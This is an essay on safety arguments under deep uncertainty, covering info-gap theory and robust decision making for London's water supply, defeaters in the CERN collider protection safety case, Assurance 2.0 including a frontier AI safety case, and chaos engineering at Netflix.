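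Baum doubts that resilience would help much against some catastrophes, such as those caused by a superintelligent AI or an extraterrestrial civilisation, because both would be far more powerful than humanity. He argues that it may be more effective to reduce the probability that such threats arise. Estimates of these probabilities would be very rough, but he thinks AI is the more probable threat because people are working on building it. He was writing before resilience had much of a place in AI policy.

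In terms of the five premises, such an opponent could disable several defences together, and the harm could become permanent before anyone could respond. The same reasoning applies to less exotic threats that leave no working system to recover. Following Baum's advice on these threats means returning to hazard-directed work, because people can deliberately make a threat less likely only if they have some idea of what it is.

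## Robust planning for London's water supply

Baum thinks that people can usually make a rough estimate of a threat, but different experts may make very different ones. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on probabilities, or on the model itself. London's water planners face it when they consider a reservoir that should last for generations, because nobody knows how much rain will fall or how many people will live in the city over that time. One way to choose a plan is to rate each option by how well it would work if the forecasts were wrong. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed a method of this kind called robust decision making, and the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed another called info-gap theory. If these methods also work for safety measures, engineers could justify the cost of a generic defence without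 estimating how likely an unforeseen accident is.

### Reservoirs, pipes and meters

The Thames basin supplies London with water. In *Many-objective optimization and visual analytics reveal key trade-offs for London's water supply*, Lambert, Matrosov and colleagues considered a new reservoir, transfers from elsewhere, storing water underground, reusing wastewater and desalinating brackish groundwater, as well as ways to reduce demand, such as repairing leaks, making water meters compulsory and varying prices by season. They found that refurbishing old pipes raises the capital cost but makes the supply more reliable. They argue that planners who look only for the cheapest plan that meets a reliability target overlook some good combinations of these measures. Walsh, Blenkinsop and colleagues conclude that the Thames basin needs both new supplies and lower demand.

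English water companies have traditionally allowed for uncertainty with a margin called target headroom, the amount by which supply should exceed forecast demand. Planners estimate a probability distribution for the errors in their forecasts and set the margin at a fixed point on it. For example, if they think there is a 1 in 20 chance that the forecasts will be wrong by more than 150 million litres a day, they might keep that much in reserve. To set the margin this way, a company has to trust the distribution, and its planners do not examine futures beyond the chosen point.

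Another established rule is to spend more on supply until the last pound saves only a pound's worth of expected damage from restrictions on water use. *Risk, robustness and water resources planning under uncertainty*, a study of London, warns that this may not give a robust system if the climate changes. It also rates a plan by whether it keeps the risk of restrictions tolerable across many possible futures.

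### Robust decision making

In the early 1980s, RAND's analysts disagreed about the value of computer simulations of war. When British ships sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, everyone knew which forces would fight, and sceptics challenged the modellers to predict what would happen. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations were for insight. Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes later built a method on the idea that a model can help people choose even when nobody trusts its predictions. Analysts run the model many times under different assumptions and look for plans that do well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures.

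The planners start by agreeing on their goals, the options, the uncertain quantities and a model that connects them. Suppose they run a plan for London through 1,000 simulated futures, and it misses its target in 300. A statistical search finds that 270 of these failures are among the 320 futures in which river flow drops by more than 15 per cent and the population grows faster than forecast. The planners learn which combination threatens their plan without estimating how likely it is. They could respond by buying a site for a desalination plant now and building the plant only if river flow and population cross set levels. They would then run the new plan through the same futures to see whether it fails less often.

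RAND's analysts use the term "signposts" for the trends that planners watch. A plan with signposts is somewhat like a generic defence, because it relies on monitoring and response as well as on a correct forecast. According to Lempert's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), the aim is to manage uncertainty through the choice of action instead of relying on science to reduce all of it. In *Selecting Portfolios of Water Supply and Demand Management Strategies Under Uncertainty*, Matrosov, Padula and Harou (2013) applied robust decision making to the Thames system and compared it with economic optimisation, which looks for the lowest-cost plan.

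### Info-gap theory

Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory from his work on the reliability of machines and structures. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* describes robustness as how wrong a planner's data and models can be while the plan still gives an adequate result. Planners start with a best estimate of the uncertain quantities and the largest loss they can accept. They then test values further and further from the estimate, in every direction, until the plan's loss exceeds that limit.

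Let *U*(*h*) be the set of all values within distance *h* of the best estimate, so that *U*(0) contains only the estimate itself. Let *L*(*d*, *u*) be the loss from plan *d* if the true value is *u*, and *L*<sub>c</sub> the largest acceptable loss. The robustness of the plan is

*ĥ*(*d*) = max { *h* ≥ 0 : *L*(*d*, *u*) ≤ *L*<sub>c</sub> for every *u* in *U*(*h*) }

A plan's robustness is the largest distance from the best estimate at which its worst outcome still meets the requirement. The planner prefers the most robust plan. The calculation uses no probabilities.

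Suppose London must choose between two plans. Plan A is a reservoir sized for the droughts on record. Plan B combines leak repairs, compulsory meters and a small desalination plant. The loss is the number of days of severe restrictions in a decade, and each unit of *h* means rivers run 5 per cent lower than forecast. Within distance *h*, the loss is at most 2 + 4*h* days under plan A and 5 + *h* days under plan B.

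If the city can accept 10 days, plan A tolerates *h* = 2, because 2 + 4 × 2 = 10, and plan B tolerates *h* = 5, because 5 + 5 = 10. Plan A can cope with rivers 10 per cent lower than forecast and plan B with rivers 25 per cent lower. If the city can accept only 4 days, plan A tolerates *h* = 0.5, and plan B fails even if the forecast is right.

| Days of restrictions the city can accept | Distance plan A tolerates | Distance plan B tolerates |
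|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | fails at the estimate |
| 4 | 0.5 | fails at the estimate |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 |

The first row illustrates Ben-Haim's general point that a plan has no robustness if people require it to do as well as their best knowledge predicts, because any unfavourable error will make it fall short. He uses the term "innovation dilemma" for a choice between an option that looks better and one that is less uncertain.

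Plan A is like a defence tuned to listed hazards, because its designers fitted it to droughts they knew about. It is the better plan if their estimate of the future is accurate, but its results get worse quickly if the estimate is wrong. Plan B is like a generic defence, because lower demand and fewer leaks ease a shortage whatever caused it. It leads to three more days of restrictions than plan A if the estimate is accurate, but its results get worse more slowly as the error grows. If the city can accept more than 6 days of restrictions, it has a reason to prefer plan B, without anyone having to estimate the probability of a severe drought. If its limit is lower, the same reasoning favours plan A, so info-gap theory does not always favour generic defences.

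In robust decision making, analysts often compare plans by regret, which is how much more a plan loses in a given future than the best available plan. At the estimate, plan B has a regret of 3 days. At *h* = 5, plan A loses 22 days and plan B loses 10, so plan A has a regret of 12. If the analysts examine futures out to *h* = 5, plan B has the smaller maximum regret. If they stop at *h* = 1.5, plan A does, with a maximum of 1.5 days. The preference changes at *h* = 2. The analysts do not need a best estimate, but the result depends on how wide a range of futures they examine.

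They can also work out how much the experts need to agree on. Suppose the only possible futures are the estimate and a dry one at *h* = 5, and let *p* be the probability of the dry one. The expected loss is 2 + 20*p* days for plan A and 5 + 5*p* days for plan B, so plan B has the lower expected loss when *p* is above 20 per cent. Experts who think the probability is 30 per cent and experts who think it is 70 per cent can therefore both support plan B.

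### A comparison on climate policy

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, applied both methods to the same problem, choosing a path for greenhouse gas emissions. They included the possibility that the climate changes abruptly past a threshold, and let policymakers learn about the threshold over time. The model came from an earlier paper by McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* It extends DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate, by adding a possible collapse of the ocean circulation that carries warm water north through the Atlantic. In the model, the collapse begins if carbon dioxide passes an unknown level.

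Hall and colleagues compared four strategies in 2,662 possible futures, which differed in four uncertain quantities. Info-gap theory and robust decision making led to "similar but not identical" recommendations. They trace the differences to the order of the analysis and to how each method treats gains, losses and imprecise probabilities. Info-gap theory, for example, has a separate measure, opportuneness, of the smallest favourable surprise that could produce an unusually good result. In robust decision making, analysts can try several sets of probabilities and see whether the choice changes.

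The comparison was fair in one respect, since Lempert had helped develop one method and Jim Hall had published work using the other. But the similar recommendations are weak evidence that either method finds good policies, because both analyses took their losses from the same model. Any effect of warming that the model left out would be missing from both.

Hall and colleagues wrote in a preprint that neither method strictly ranks the options, and that both summarise trade-offs for people to judge. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2011), the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich responded that this contradicts Ben-Haim's own books, in which planners set a requirement and choose the most robust option. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because each requirement gives a ranking, but the planner can try several requirements and may change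 their mind about which to set, as the city might after reading the table of plans A and B.

### Sniedovich's objection

Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006, mostly on his own website but also in journals, and calls it a "voodoo decision theory". His main objection is that planners use the theory when they admit their best estimate may be badly wrong, but then search for failures only around it. In *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022), he identifies info-gap robustness with the radius of stability, a measure engineers have used since about 1960 of how far a system can be disturbed before it becomes unstable. He accepts the measure for small disturbances. But since info-gap theory gives no probabilities, a planner has no grounds for thinking that the truth lies near the estimate rather than far from it.

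Suppose London has a plan C that brings in water from another region, under a contract that allows the transfer only once a shortage is severe. Plan C breaks the 10-day limit in futures between distances 1 and 1.2, where the shortage is already harmful but not yet severe enough for the transfer to start. It meets the limit everywhere else out to distance 10. Info-gap robustness is the distance to the first failure, which is 1 for plan C and 5 for plan B, so info-gap theory favours plan B. But plan B fails at every distance from 5 to 10, which is half the range, while plan C fails in only 2 per cent of it.

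An analyst using robust decision making would see the whole range and probably prefer plan C, or renegotiate the contract. Sniedovich wants this kind of search, across all possible values or a good sample of them. He points out that Hall and colleagues could easily have done one, since four strategies in 2,662 futures give only 10,648 results to calculate.

Some users of the theory have tried to justify searching near the estimate. Sniedovich quotes a 2009 paper by Hall and a co-author that assumes values become less likely the further they are from the estimate, and a 2010 paper by Hall and another co-author that assumes the true value will cluster around it to some extent. Under either assumption the method makes sense, because a failure near the estimate matters more than one far away. But Sniedovich finds no such assumption in Ben-Haim's books, and either one requires some of the knowledge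 of probabilities that the theory was supposed to do without.

Ben-Haim rejects Sniedovich's related criticism that info-gap robustness is a form of the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst case. The abstract of Ben-Haim's 2019 chapter on the theory states that an info-gap analysis does not presume knowledge of a worst case. This is also a reply to the demand for a wider search, because a planner can search the whole range only after deciding where it ends, and nobody knows how dry the Thames basin could become. Any plan fails if the rivers run low enough, so it is reasonable to ask how far conditions can worsen before a given plan fails.

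This answer is a good reason not to insist on a known worst case, but it does not explain why distance from a poor estimate should decide which plan is better. It seems fair to assume that a forecast of river flow over the next 20 years is probably close to the truth. That assumption is much harder to defend over 80 years, and a planner who uses info-gap theory should at least look for cases like plan C.

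Another difficulty is that the ranking of plans can depend on the units of distance. Suppose that one plan fails when river flow drops 20 per cent below forecast, another fails when demand rises 10 per cent above it, and neither is affected by errors in the other quantity. If one unit of distance means a 10 per cent error in either quantity, the plans' robustness is 2 and 1. If the planners think that demand is easier to forecast, they might let one unit mean a 20 per cent error in flow but only a 4 per cent error in demand. Robustness is then 1 and 2.5, which reverses the ranking. When planners choose the units, they are judging which errors are more likely, even though they write down no probabilities.

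### From a robust plan to a safety case

Ben-Haim presents info-gap theory as a way to manage unknown unknowns. In i2Insights' *Managing innovation dilemmas*, he recommends that people identify the outcomes they cannot do without, then choose the option that secures them over the widest range of surprise. These surprises have to be errors in something the model contains, which is a problem for a safety engineer. Analysts can vary river flow, demand or the carbon dioxide level at which the ocean circulation collapses, because these quantities are already in the model. Varying them cannot account for an unidentified hazard, because that hazard is not in the model.

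Suppose London chooses plan B and connects the meters, pressure controls and desalination plant to one computer system. Nobody has considered that a software fault could shut the system down. Over a decade, such faults would add 1 day of restrictions to plan A, which uses the system very little, and 8 days to plan B. The true worst losses are then 3 + 4*h* days for plan A and 13 + *h* days for plan B. With a limit of 10 days, plan A tolerates a distance of 1.75 from the estimate, while plan B fails even at the estimate. The planners' calculation was correct for the hazards in their model, but it favoured the wrong plan. A preference between two defences still holds once unlisted hazards are included only if those hazards do not add much more loss to the preferred one.

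Planners can reduce this problem by modelling effects instead of causes. They could vary the share of London's supply that is missing and the time it takes to restore, instead of varying only river flow. A drought, a burst main, a cyberattack and a strike would then all appear as missing water, and so would an interruption whose cause nobody had thought of. The American order on portable reactor equipment similarly defines the emergency by the state of the plant. Info-gap theory allows some of this, because planners can treat the shape of a relationship as uncertain, as well as the numbers in it. But a harmful chemical that nobody tests for would not appear as missing water, so the argument still needs the coverage premise.

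Even within the model, neither method shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. Plan B copes with rivers up to 25 per cent lower than forecast, whether the chance of a larger drop is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 3. A regulator might accept the plan in the first case and would probably refuse it in the second, but the robustness figure is the same in both. Similarly, the plan with the smallest regret may only be the best of several dangerous ones. The 20 per cent threshold helps the experts choose between the plans but doesn't show whether either is safe enough.

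An engineer could still use these methods in a safety case to support a narrower claim. For example, the water company might claim that plan B keeps restrictions within 10 days a decade at any river flow down to 25 per cent below forecast, while plan A does so only down to 10 per cent below. This would support choosing a generic defence over a tuned one. A critic with access to the model could disprove the claim about plan B by finding just one river flow in that range at which restrictions exceed 10 days a decade. Sniedovich asked Hall's team for the function that gave each strategy's result in each future, but learned that a computer program generated the results and that the paper did not specify the function, so he could not check them. The company would need other evidence that larger drops in river flow are rare enough to accept, and that hazards outside the model would not affect plan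 B especially badly.

Robust decision making includes a technique, assumption-based planning, for finding what a model has left out. RAND's analysts developed it for the US Army, which had to rethink its plans after the Cold War. They read a written plan and pick out the assumptions, stated or unstated, that would make it fail if they were wrong, then ask which of these could prove wrong during the plan's lifetime. An outsider who read plan B this way might ask whether the company assumes that the control system always works. The planners could then add a backup, or put the fault into the model and recalculate. The technique finds only what a reader thinks to question, and any fault it finds becomes one more listed hazard.

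## Eliminative argumentation at the Large Hadron Collider

Engineers who use eliminative argumentation look for reasons to doubt a safety case, much as RAND's analysts look for reasons to doubt a plan in assumption-based planning. They write down every specific reason they can find, show how they have removed the doubts they could, and leave the rest on record. They can therefore state in the safety case itself that the hazard log may be missing some hazards, whereas someone making a hazard-directed argument would assume that the log is complete.

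### Three kinds of defeater and a count

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the reasoning that connects them. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to a claim. An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is not valid. An undercutting defeater is a condition under which the evidence could be valid and the conclusion still wrong.

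The swimming pool company claims that its sensor prevents too much chlorine, and offers the monthly test as evidence. If a lifeguard measured far too much chlorine while the pump was running, that would be a rebutting defeater. Proof that staff had filled in the test records without doing the tests would be an undermining defeater. The possibility that the sensor passes every test but samples still water on a day when the pool gets too much chlorine is an undercutting defeater. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) gives a hazard as an example of a rebutting defeater, because its presence contradicts the claim that the system is safe. A hazard log is therefore largely a list of rebutting defeaters.

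The theory behind the method goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 described how to reach general laws by ruling out alternatives. Confidence in a claim grows as people remove reasons to doubt it, and a successful test adds confidence only once somebody can say which doubt it removes. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. They break the objections down into six specific doubts, for example that the experts reviewed an outdated design or that too few users tried the keypad. The engineers in the example have removed four, but they have not ruled out that the users were untypical or used the device in untypical conditions. Goodenough and colleagues write this result as 4|6, read as "four out of six".

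The score 4|6 counts only doubts that somebody raised, and one of the two left over might matter more than the other four together, so it does not mean a 67 per cent chance that the markings are clear. The score also depends on how finely people divide the doubts. If the pool company has two doubts, about a wrong chlorine dose and about electric shock, and has removed only the first, it scores 1|2. If it splits the wrong dose into too much, too little and too late, it scores 3|4 without learning anything new. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, a NASA report, cites an example from Goodenough's own team in which the same claim and evidence give these same two scores.

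Graydon traces the notation to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who used it for tests of a hypothesis ranked by importance. Each test repeated the conditions of the earlier ones and added another, so a hypothesis that passed test 4 had also passed tests 1 to 3. The engineers' doubts have no such order, so 4|6 does not show which four are gone. Goodenough and colleagues advise readers to concentrate on the doubts that remain. Graydon wants the engineers' measure to have a different name, and wants regulators to know that its validity still needs careful study. His caution seems right, because the 2013 definition gives a claim total confidence once people have removed every *identified* doubt, which is like inferring that a system is safe because every identified hazard is controlled.

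### What the protection system does

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, sends two beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring at nearly the speed of light. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) compares a single beam to an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. A beam that strays from its path can wreck part of the collider. The machine protection system is meant to prevent this, so the harm in this safety case is damage to equipment.

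About 4,000 monitors around the ring detect particles escaping from the beams. If the losses are too high, the monitors withdraw a signal called the beam permit, and magnets dump the beams by diverting them into a large graphite block. The sequence has to finish within 400 microseconds. The monitors have up to 80 microseconds to report a loss, and the interlock that passes on the dump request may take up to 120. The dump may take another 178, because the magnets wait up to one turn of the beam around the ring for a gap and need a further turn to empty the ring. The worst case is therefore 378 microseconds, which leaves 22 to spare. Few generic defences have such exact figures for their recoverability premise.

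The system combines hazard-directed and generic protection. About 200 connections from other equipment let the interlock dump the beams when a particular device enters an unsafe state, ideally before any particles escape. The loss monitors provide generic protection by reacting to escaping particles, whether the cause is a gas molecule in the pipe, a badly adjusted magnet or something nobody has listed.

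### The argument and its 105 doubts

Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety consultancy, worked with university researchers to write a safety case for the system from public documents. Four engineers spent about 92 working days on it. Millet, Diemert and colleagues presented it at the SAFECOMP conference in 2023, in *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, as an example for others to study, since companies rarely publish their safety cases. They count 509 nodes, or boxes in the diagram, while Viger and colleagues count 506. Both papers report 146 claims and 105 defeaters.

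The top claim is that the system protects the collider against damage from potential beam losses. It has four branches, one for each main part of the system. One smaller claim is that the interlock will pass on the loss of the beam permit in less than 100 microseconds. Under this claim the engineers wrote four defeaters, one for each way they could foresee the message being blocked or delayed. One is that the loop of cable carrying the permit might be damaged. The engineers answer that the loop carries a continuous signal, so cutting the cable stops the signal, which the dumping system treats as a request to dump the beam.

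The argument leaves out the other main danger, an uncontrolled release of the energy stored in the magnet circuits. Such a release caused the collider's worst accident. In September 2008, with no beam in the machine, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets caused damage that took more than a year to repair.

The engineers rated how well the public documents answered each doubt, and three senior CERN experts then reviewed the argument and the ratings.

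| How well the documents answered the doubt | Doubts before the review | Doubts after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Precisely, with the countermeasures | 13 | 23 |
| In detail, but the countermeasures were not simple or obvious | 50 | 57 |
| Only indirectly | 24 | 14 |
| Not at all | 6 | 3 |
| Residual risk, with no countermeasure | 9 | 7 |
| Doubt not relevant | 3 | 1 |

Ten doubts stayed open, seven as residual risks and three that the documents did not explore. Millet and colleagues describe them as unmitigated risks that CERN's experts confirmed as valid. Viger and colleagues write more cautiously that the experts confirmed the ten as relevant and that the public documents did not deal with them in detail. CERN may have answers that the engineers did not find, as it did for five other doubts that its experts cleared up during the review. Neither paper lists the ten, although the full argument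 is public. Viger and colleagues mention a doubt that the review left undeveloped, about a sudden loss of power to the dumping system.

Millet and colleagues call a doubt residual if it is unresolved but acceptable, and undeveloped if no resolution is available. In practice the engineers also left doubts as residual when they could not find evidence in the public documents. Failing to find evidence is different from accepting a doubt, and only CERN could decide to accept doubts about its own machine.

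The doubts, or defeaters, were most useful for finding connections between the parts of the system. Each engineer wrote one branch, and the team found six places where one branch depended on another, all of them underneath defeaters. For instance, the absorbers can safely take up stray particles only if the beam has its normal density, and the loss monitors, which are in another branch, check this. The engineers also found that they had been using "signal", "communicate" and "provide" to mean the same thing, which confused reviewers. Viger and colleagues recommend writing such an argument while the system is being designed, when the designers still remember their reasons.

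They call the cost negligible next to the roughly 200 million dollars spent on the protection system. It would be more useful to compare the results with what the engineers would have found in 92 days of conventional hazard analysis, but the study did not do this. They know of only a handful of earlier evaluations in practice. One covered seven industrial systems and reported its lessons informally.

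### Following the doubt about missing hazards

"Some hazards have not been identified" is an undercutting defeater. In the keypad example, Goodenough and colleagues attach a version of it to the rule that if all identified design errors are under control, entry errors are too. At the collider, an engineer could raise the same doubt about the list of four foreseeable ways to block the dump request, since there may be a fifth.

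Engineers can reduce this doubt by listing effects before causes. When the interlock requests a dump, the permit signal can disappear in time, disappear late or stay on. These are the only logical possibilities, so the list is complete. Any fault that interrupts the signal leads to a dump, whether it is a cut cable, a dead power supply or something nobody imagined, so engineers don't have to list such faults. The remaining, narrower doubt is that an unlisted fault could delay the signal's disappearance or keep the signal on.

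A second search also helps if different people do it. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. Two teams can estimate the number of hazards in the same way. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's hazards, which suggests that it found about two-thirds of all hazards and that the total is about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about 10 are still missing. This assumes that the teams work separately and that every hazard is equally easy to find. A hazard that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other, so the true number is probably higher. CERN's experts reviewed the consultants' list instead of writing their own, so nobody can make this estimate for the collider.

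Operating experience is a third source of evidence. CERN's post-mortem system analyses the collider's data after each experiment, and a beam dump with no listed cause would reveal a gap in the hazard list. Years without such a dump are reassuring, but only about conditions in which the collider has already run.

Engineers cannot completely rule out unlisted hazards, because every search they cite as evidence could have missed one. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise further doubts, and say that in practice engineers stop when no further doubt seems credible. This rule works reasonably well for doubts about a particular cable or test, but poorly for missing hazards, because nobody can judge whether a hazard is credible until someone has thought of it.

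The engineers can still limit the harm from an unlisted fault with a generic defence. They can answer the doubt with a new claim that if such a fault makes the beam unstable, the loss monitors will detect it and dump the beam in time. Each of the five premises of a generic-defence argument then supplies a defeater to that claim.

| Premise | Defeater | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The fault does damage without first sending particles past a monitor | Monitors all round the ring, closest together near critical parts |
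| Independence | The fault also misleads the monitors, for example through a wrong figure for the beam energy, which they use to set their thresholds | Checks on the figure, and other inputs to the interlock that do not use it |
| No new harm | The dump does damage because the magnets fire outside the gap in the beam | Absorbers in the paths that stray particles could take |
| Recoverability | The damage takes less than 378 microseconds | Calculations for known faults |
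| Testability | No safe test resembles the real fault | Deliberate losses from weak beams |

When CERN's experts reviewed the published argument, they added the defeater that the monitors might not process the beam energy correctly. This doubt is close to the one about independence.

The engineers might remove three of these five defeaters. Coverage and recoverability would stay open, because nobody can say where an unimagined fault would cause damage, or how fast. The safety case would be better than before, since a missing hazard would cause harm only if it also got past the monitors. But the count would have gone from 0|1 to 3|5, and the number of open doubts would have risen from one to two. The number of remaining doubts is therefore no better as a measure of progress than the number removed, and a reader has to consider the content of the open doubts.

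### Residual doubt in Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes defeaters part of a wider reform of safety cases. They want each step of an argument to be deductive if possible, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the claims beneath it are. An argument that deals with hazards one by one is deductive only if there is evidence that the list is complete. While a system is in development, they would let engineers fill such a gap with a placeholder claim, "something missing here", which has no evidence and marks the step as unfinished.

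Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for a finished case is indefeasibility. The team making the case must have dealt with every doubt it identified and be sure that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that nobody can be certain and that a case will always have some residual doubts. A residual doubt is compatible with the standard if the team has examined it and made a conscious decision about it. A doubt that the team has not addressed breaks the standard, whether or not the team knows about it.

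Missing hazards are hard to fit into this scheme. A team doesn't know which hazards it has missed, but it can record a general doubt that some may be missing, discuss it and accept it, and the case then seems to pass. A careless safety case could include the same statement as a careful one. A regulator learns more if the team names the generic defence it is relying on and lists the defeaters still open against it, such as the two about coverage and speed at the collider.

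Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that discriminates between a claim and its opposite, the same test that a hospital's record of coping has to pass. One popular measure of this, for a claim *c* and evidence *e*, is

(*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*)) / (*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | not *c*))

The result is near 0 for worthless evidence and 1 for conclusive evidence. Suppose the claim is that a hazard list is complete, and the evidence is a fresh review that finds nothing new. If the list is complete, the review is certain to find nothing. If a hazard is missing, an outsider from another industry might notice it 3 times in 10, so the review would find nothing 7 times in 10. The result is then 0.3 / 1.7, or 0.18. The people who wrote the list might notice the gap only 1 time in 20, which gives 0.05 / 1.95, or 0.03. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low"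 or "high" to numbers, but the calculation shows how little people add by checking their own list.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a template for arguing that an advanced AI model cannot make cyberattacks worse, a type of safety case that AI developers have considered. They estimated a probability for each component of the argument and combined them. To reach 95 per cent confidence overall in a fragment with seven components, they needed 99.3 per cent in each, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95 per cent in each, overall confidence would be only 70 per cent. If the collider's 70 pieces of evidence were all essential and independent, each would need 99.93 per cent confidence to reach 95 per cent overall.

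Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to reach such levels, especially for judgements about the future, though the calculation might be less demanding where several different arguments support the same claim. They still think that trying to estimate the numbers can improve a safety case. They suggest using the estimates to decide which doubts to investigate first, along with how likely each doubt is to prove right and how much work it would take to settle. Even a reliable figure of 95 per cent would cover only the components included in the argument.

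### Finding doubts with language models

Some researchers now ask large language models to suggest defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024) describes an exploratory study of two arguments, the collider's and one about whether a small drone has enough battery charge to finish its mission. The researchers told a model to act as an expert safety analyst and find defeaters for the claims they gave it.

Viger and colleagues have tried a similar approach on six safety cases, including the collider's. They report that the models' defeaters were relevant and useful, that practitioners found them helpful, and that engineers who used them recorded a broader range of doubts. They also cite other groups whose models produced defeaters similar to those people had found. Language models sometimes invent facts, but Viger and colleagues argue that this does less harm when a model suggests doubts than when it writes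 the argument itself. A false doubt wastes an engineer's time, but false evidence can make an unsafe system look safe.

Checking whether a model raises the same doubts as the engineers is a weak test of whether it can find doubts they missed. The collider's argument has also been on the public web since early 2023, so a model may have seen it during training. A stronger test would use the safety case of a system that later had an accident, and check whether the model raises the doubt that turned out to matter. The accident would have to be too recent to be in the training data. The researchers would also have to limit the number of doubts, because a model that lists 500 for every claim will probably include the right one.

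### Who raises the doubts

The people who write a hazard list are badly placed to see what it lacks, and they often write the defeaters too. Outside engineers wrote the collider's defeaters, which is better than usual, although they worked from documents by people who knew the system. CERN's experts confirmed all 102 doubts that the engineers had rated as relevant, and identified six more that the engineers had missed or misjudged. Viger and colleagues conclude that the engineers found 94 per cent of the relevant doubts (102 of 108). But the 108 includes only doubts that at least one group thought of, so the figure does not account for hazards that both groups missed. Viger and colleagues also expect lower scores for newer systems with poorer documents.

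The engineers did worst when they dismissed doubts. They dismissed three of the 105 as irrelevant, and the experts judged two of these to be relevant. Three is a tiny sample, but dismissals deserve a second opinion because people rarely look at a dismissed doubt again. An engineer who closes a hazard log entry as "not considered credible" also risks making a mistake that nobody will notice.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed, while the developers have to answer them all. They warn that a team working entirely on its own might raise irrelevant doubts, and they expect that only experience will show how useful countercases are. Barrett and colleagues likewise recommend that an AI company use outside reviewers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in its reasoning.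 Both proposals address the bias of the people who write the safety argument, but neither helps with a hazard that is new to the whole profession.

A long record of removed doubts can also inflate confidence, because a reader who sees a hundred doubts convincingly answered may feel that the engineers have thought of everything. The record is better evidence of their diligence than of what they missed, and they can lengthen it by adding doubts that are easy to answer. Goodenough and colleagues trust engineers not to do this. According to Graydon, they reason that developers would not raise trivial doubts just to answer them, any more than they would pad a hazard log with trivial hazards. That trust may be reasonable inside a team, but a regulator has less reason to share it when the company wants a licence.

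The record would be more informative if companies tracked how often they had to reopen a closed doubt. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that a safety case is valid for a system only at a particular time, and develops the method so that confidence can fall as well as rise when new evidence arrives. A company that had closed 1,000 doubts on earlier projects and later had to reopen 20 could expect about two mistakes among the 100 closed doubts in its next safety case. It could also count the incidents whose causes had appeared on none of its lists, much as NASA's analysts used the record of early launch failures. Either figure could reveal weaknesses in the company's safety work that a score of 100|100 cannot.

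## Testing defences against failures their designers did not choose

A company that counts the incidents missing from its hazard lists learns about each gap only after something has gone wrong. Engineers can learn sooner by causing failures on purpose. They cannot deliberately cause a failure that nobody has imagined, so they use failures that the designers of the defence did not choose. A computer can pick these at random, or people can pick them without consulting the designers, like the examiner who shuts off one of a hospital's services. A defence that copes with failures its designers did not expect may also cope with one that nobody expected, but how likely that is depends on how the testers choose the failures.

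### Breaking Netflix on purpose

Netflix, the video streaming company, injects faults into its live service while customers are using it, a practice it calls chaos engineering. It began with a program called Chaos Monkey, which picks servers at random and shuts them down during working hours. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), written entirely by Netflix employees, reports that the company's engineers now routinely design every service to survive the loss of a server. Once a month, in an exercise called Chaos Kong, staff simulate the failure of an entire Amazon cloud region and redirect its users to other regions.

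Each experiment starts with a measure of normal output. Netflix uses the number of videos that customers start each second, which rises and falls predictably over the day. The engineers state a hypothesis, for example that this number will follow its usual pattern if the bookmarks service fails. That service stores where a viewer stopped watching, so without it people should still be able to watch videos from the beginning.

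*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the platform that runs the test. The platform randomly assigns 1 per cent of users to an experimental group and another 1 per cent to a control group, and sends each group's requests to its own small set of servers. It then makes every call to the bookmarks service from the experimental group fail. If that group starts fewer videos than the control group, the hypothesis is false.

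Several rules limit the damage. Experiments run only on weekdays between 9 and 5, when engineers are at work to respond. The platform checks the results every second and stops an experiment if customers are having too much trouble. Experiments running at the same time may together affect at most 5 per cent of the traffic in any region, and none may run while Netflix is moving users out of a region in difficulty. Engineers change the system hundreds of times a day, so results soon go out of date, and the platform repeats the experiments automatically.

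Netflix tests its live service because it cannot build a complete copy, and any copy would differ from the original. Other companies may be more cautious. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025) reviewed the literature on chaos engineering and found surprisingly few sources on experiments in live systems, although such experiments are one of the field's main principles.

The automated experiments at Netflix revealed several wrongly set time limits, as well as services that mattered more to customers than their owners had intended. In one experiment, the platform delayed a service's replies by about 900 milliseconds. Requests waiting for a reply took up every worker thread, and the calling service began sending all its users a fallback response. The time limit was too long for the number of threads, which someone checking each setting separately could easily have missed.

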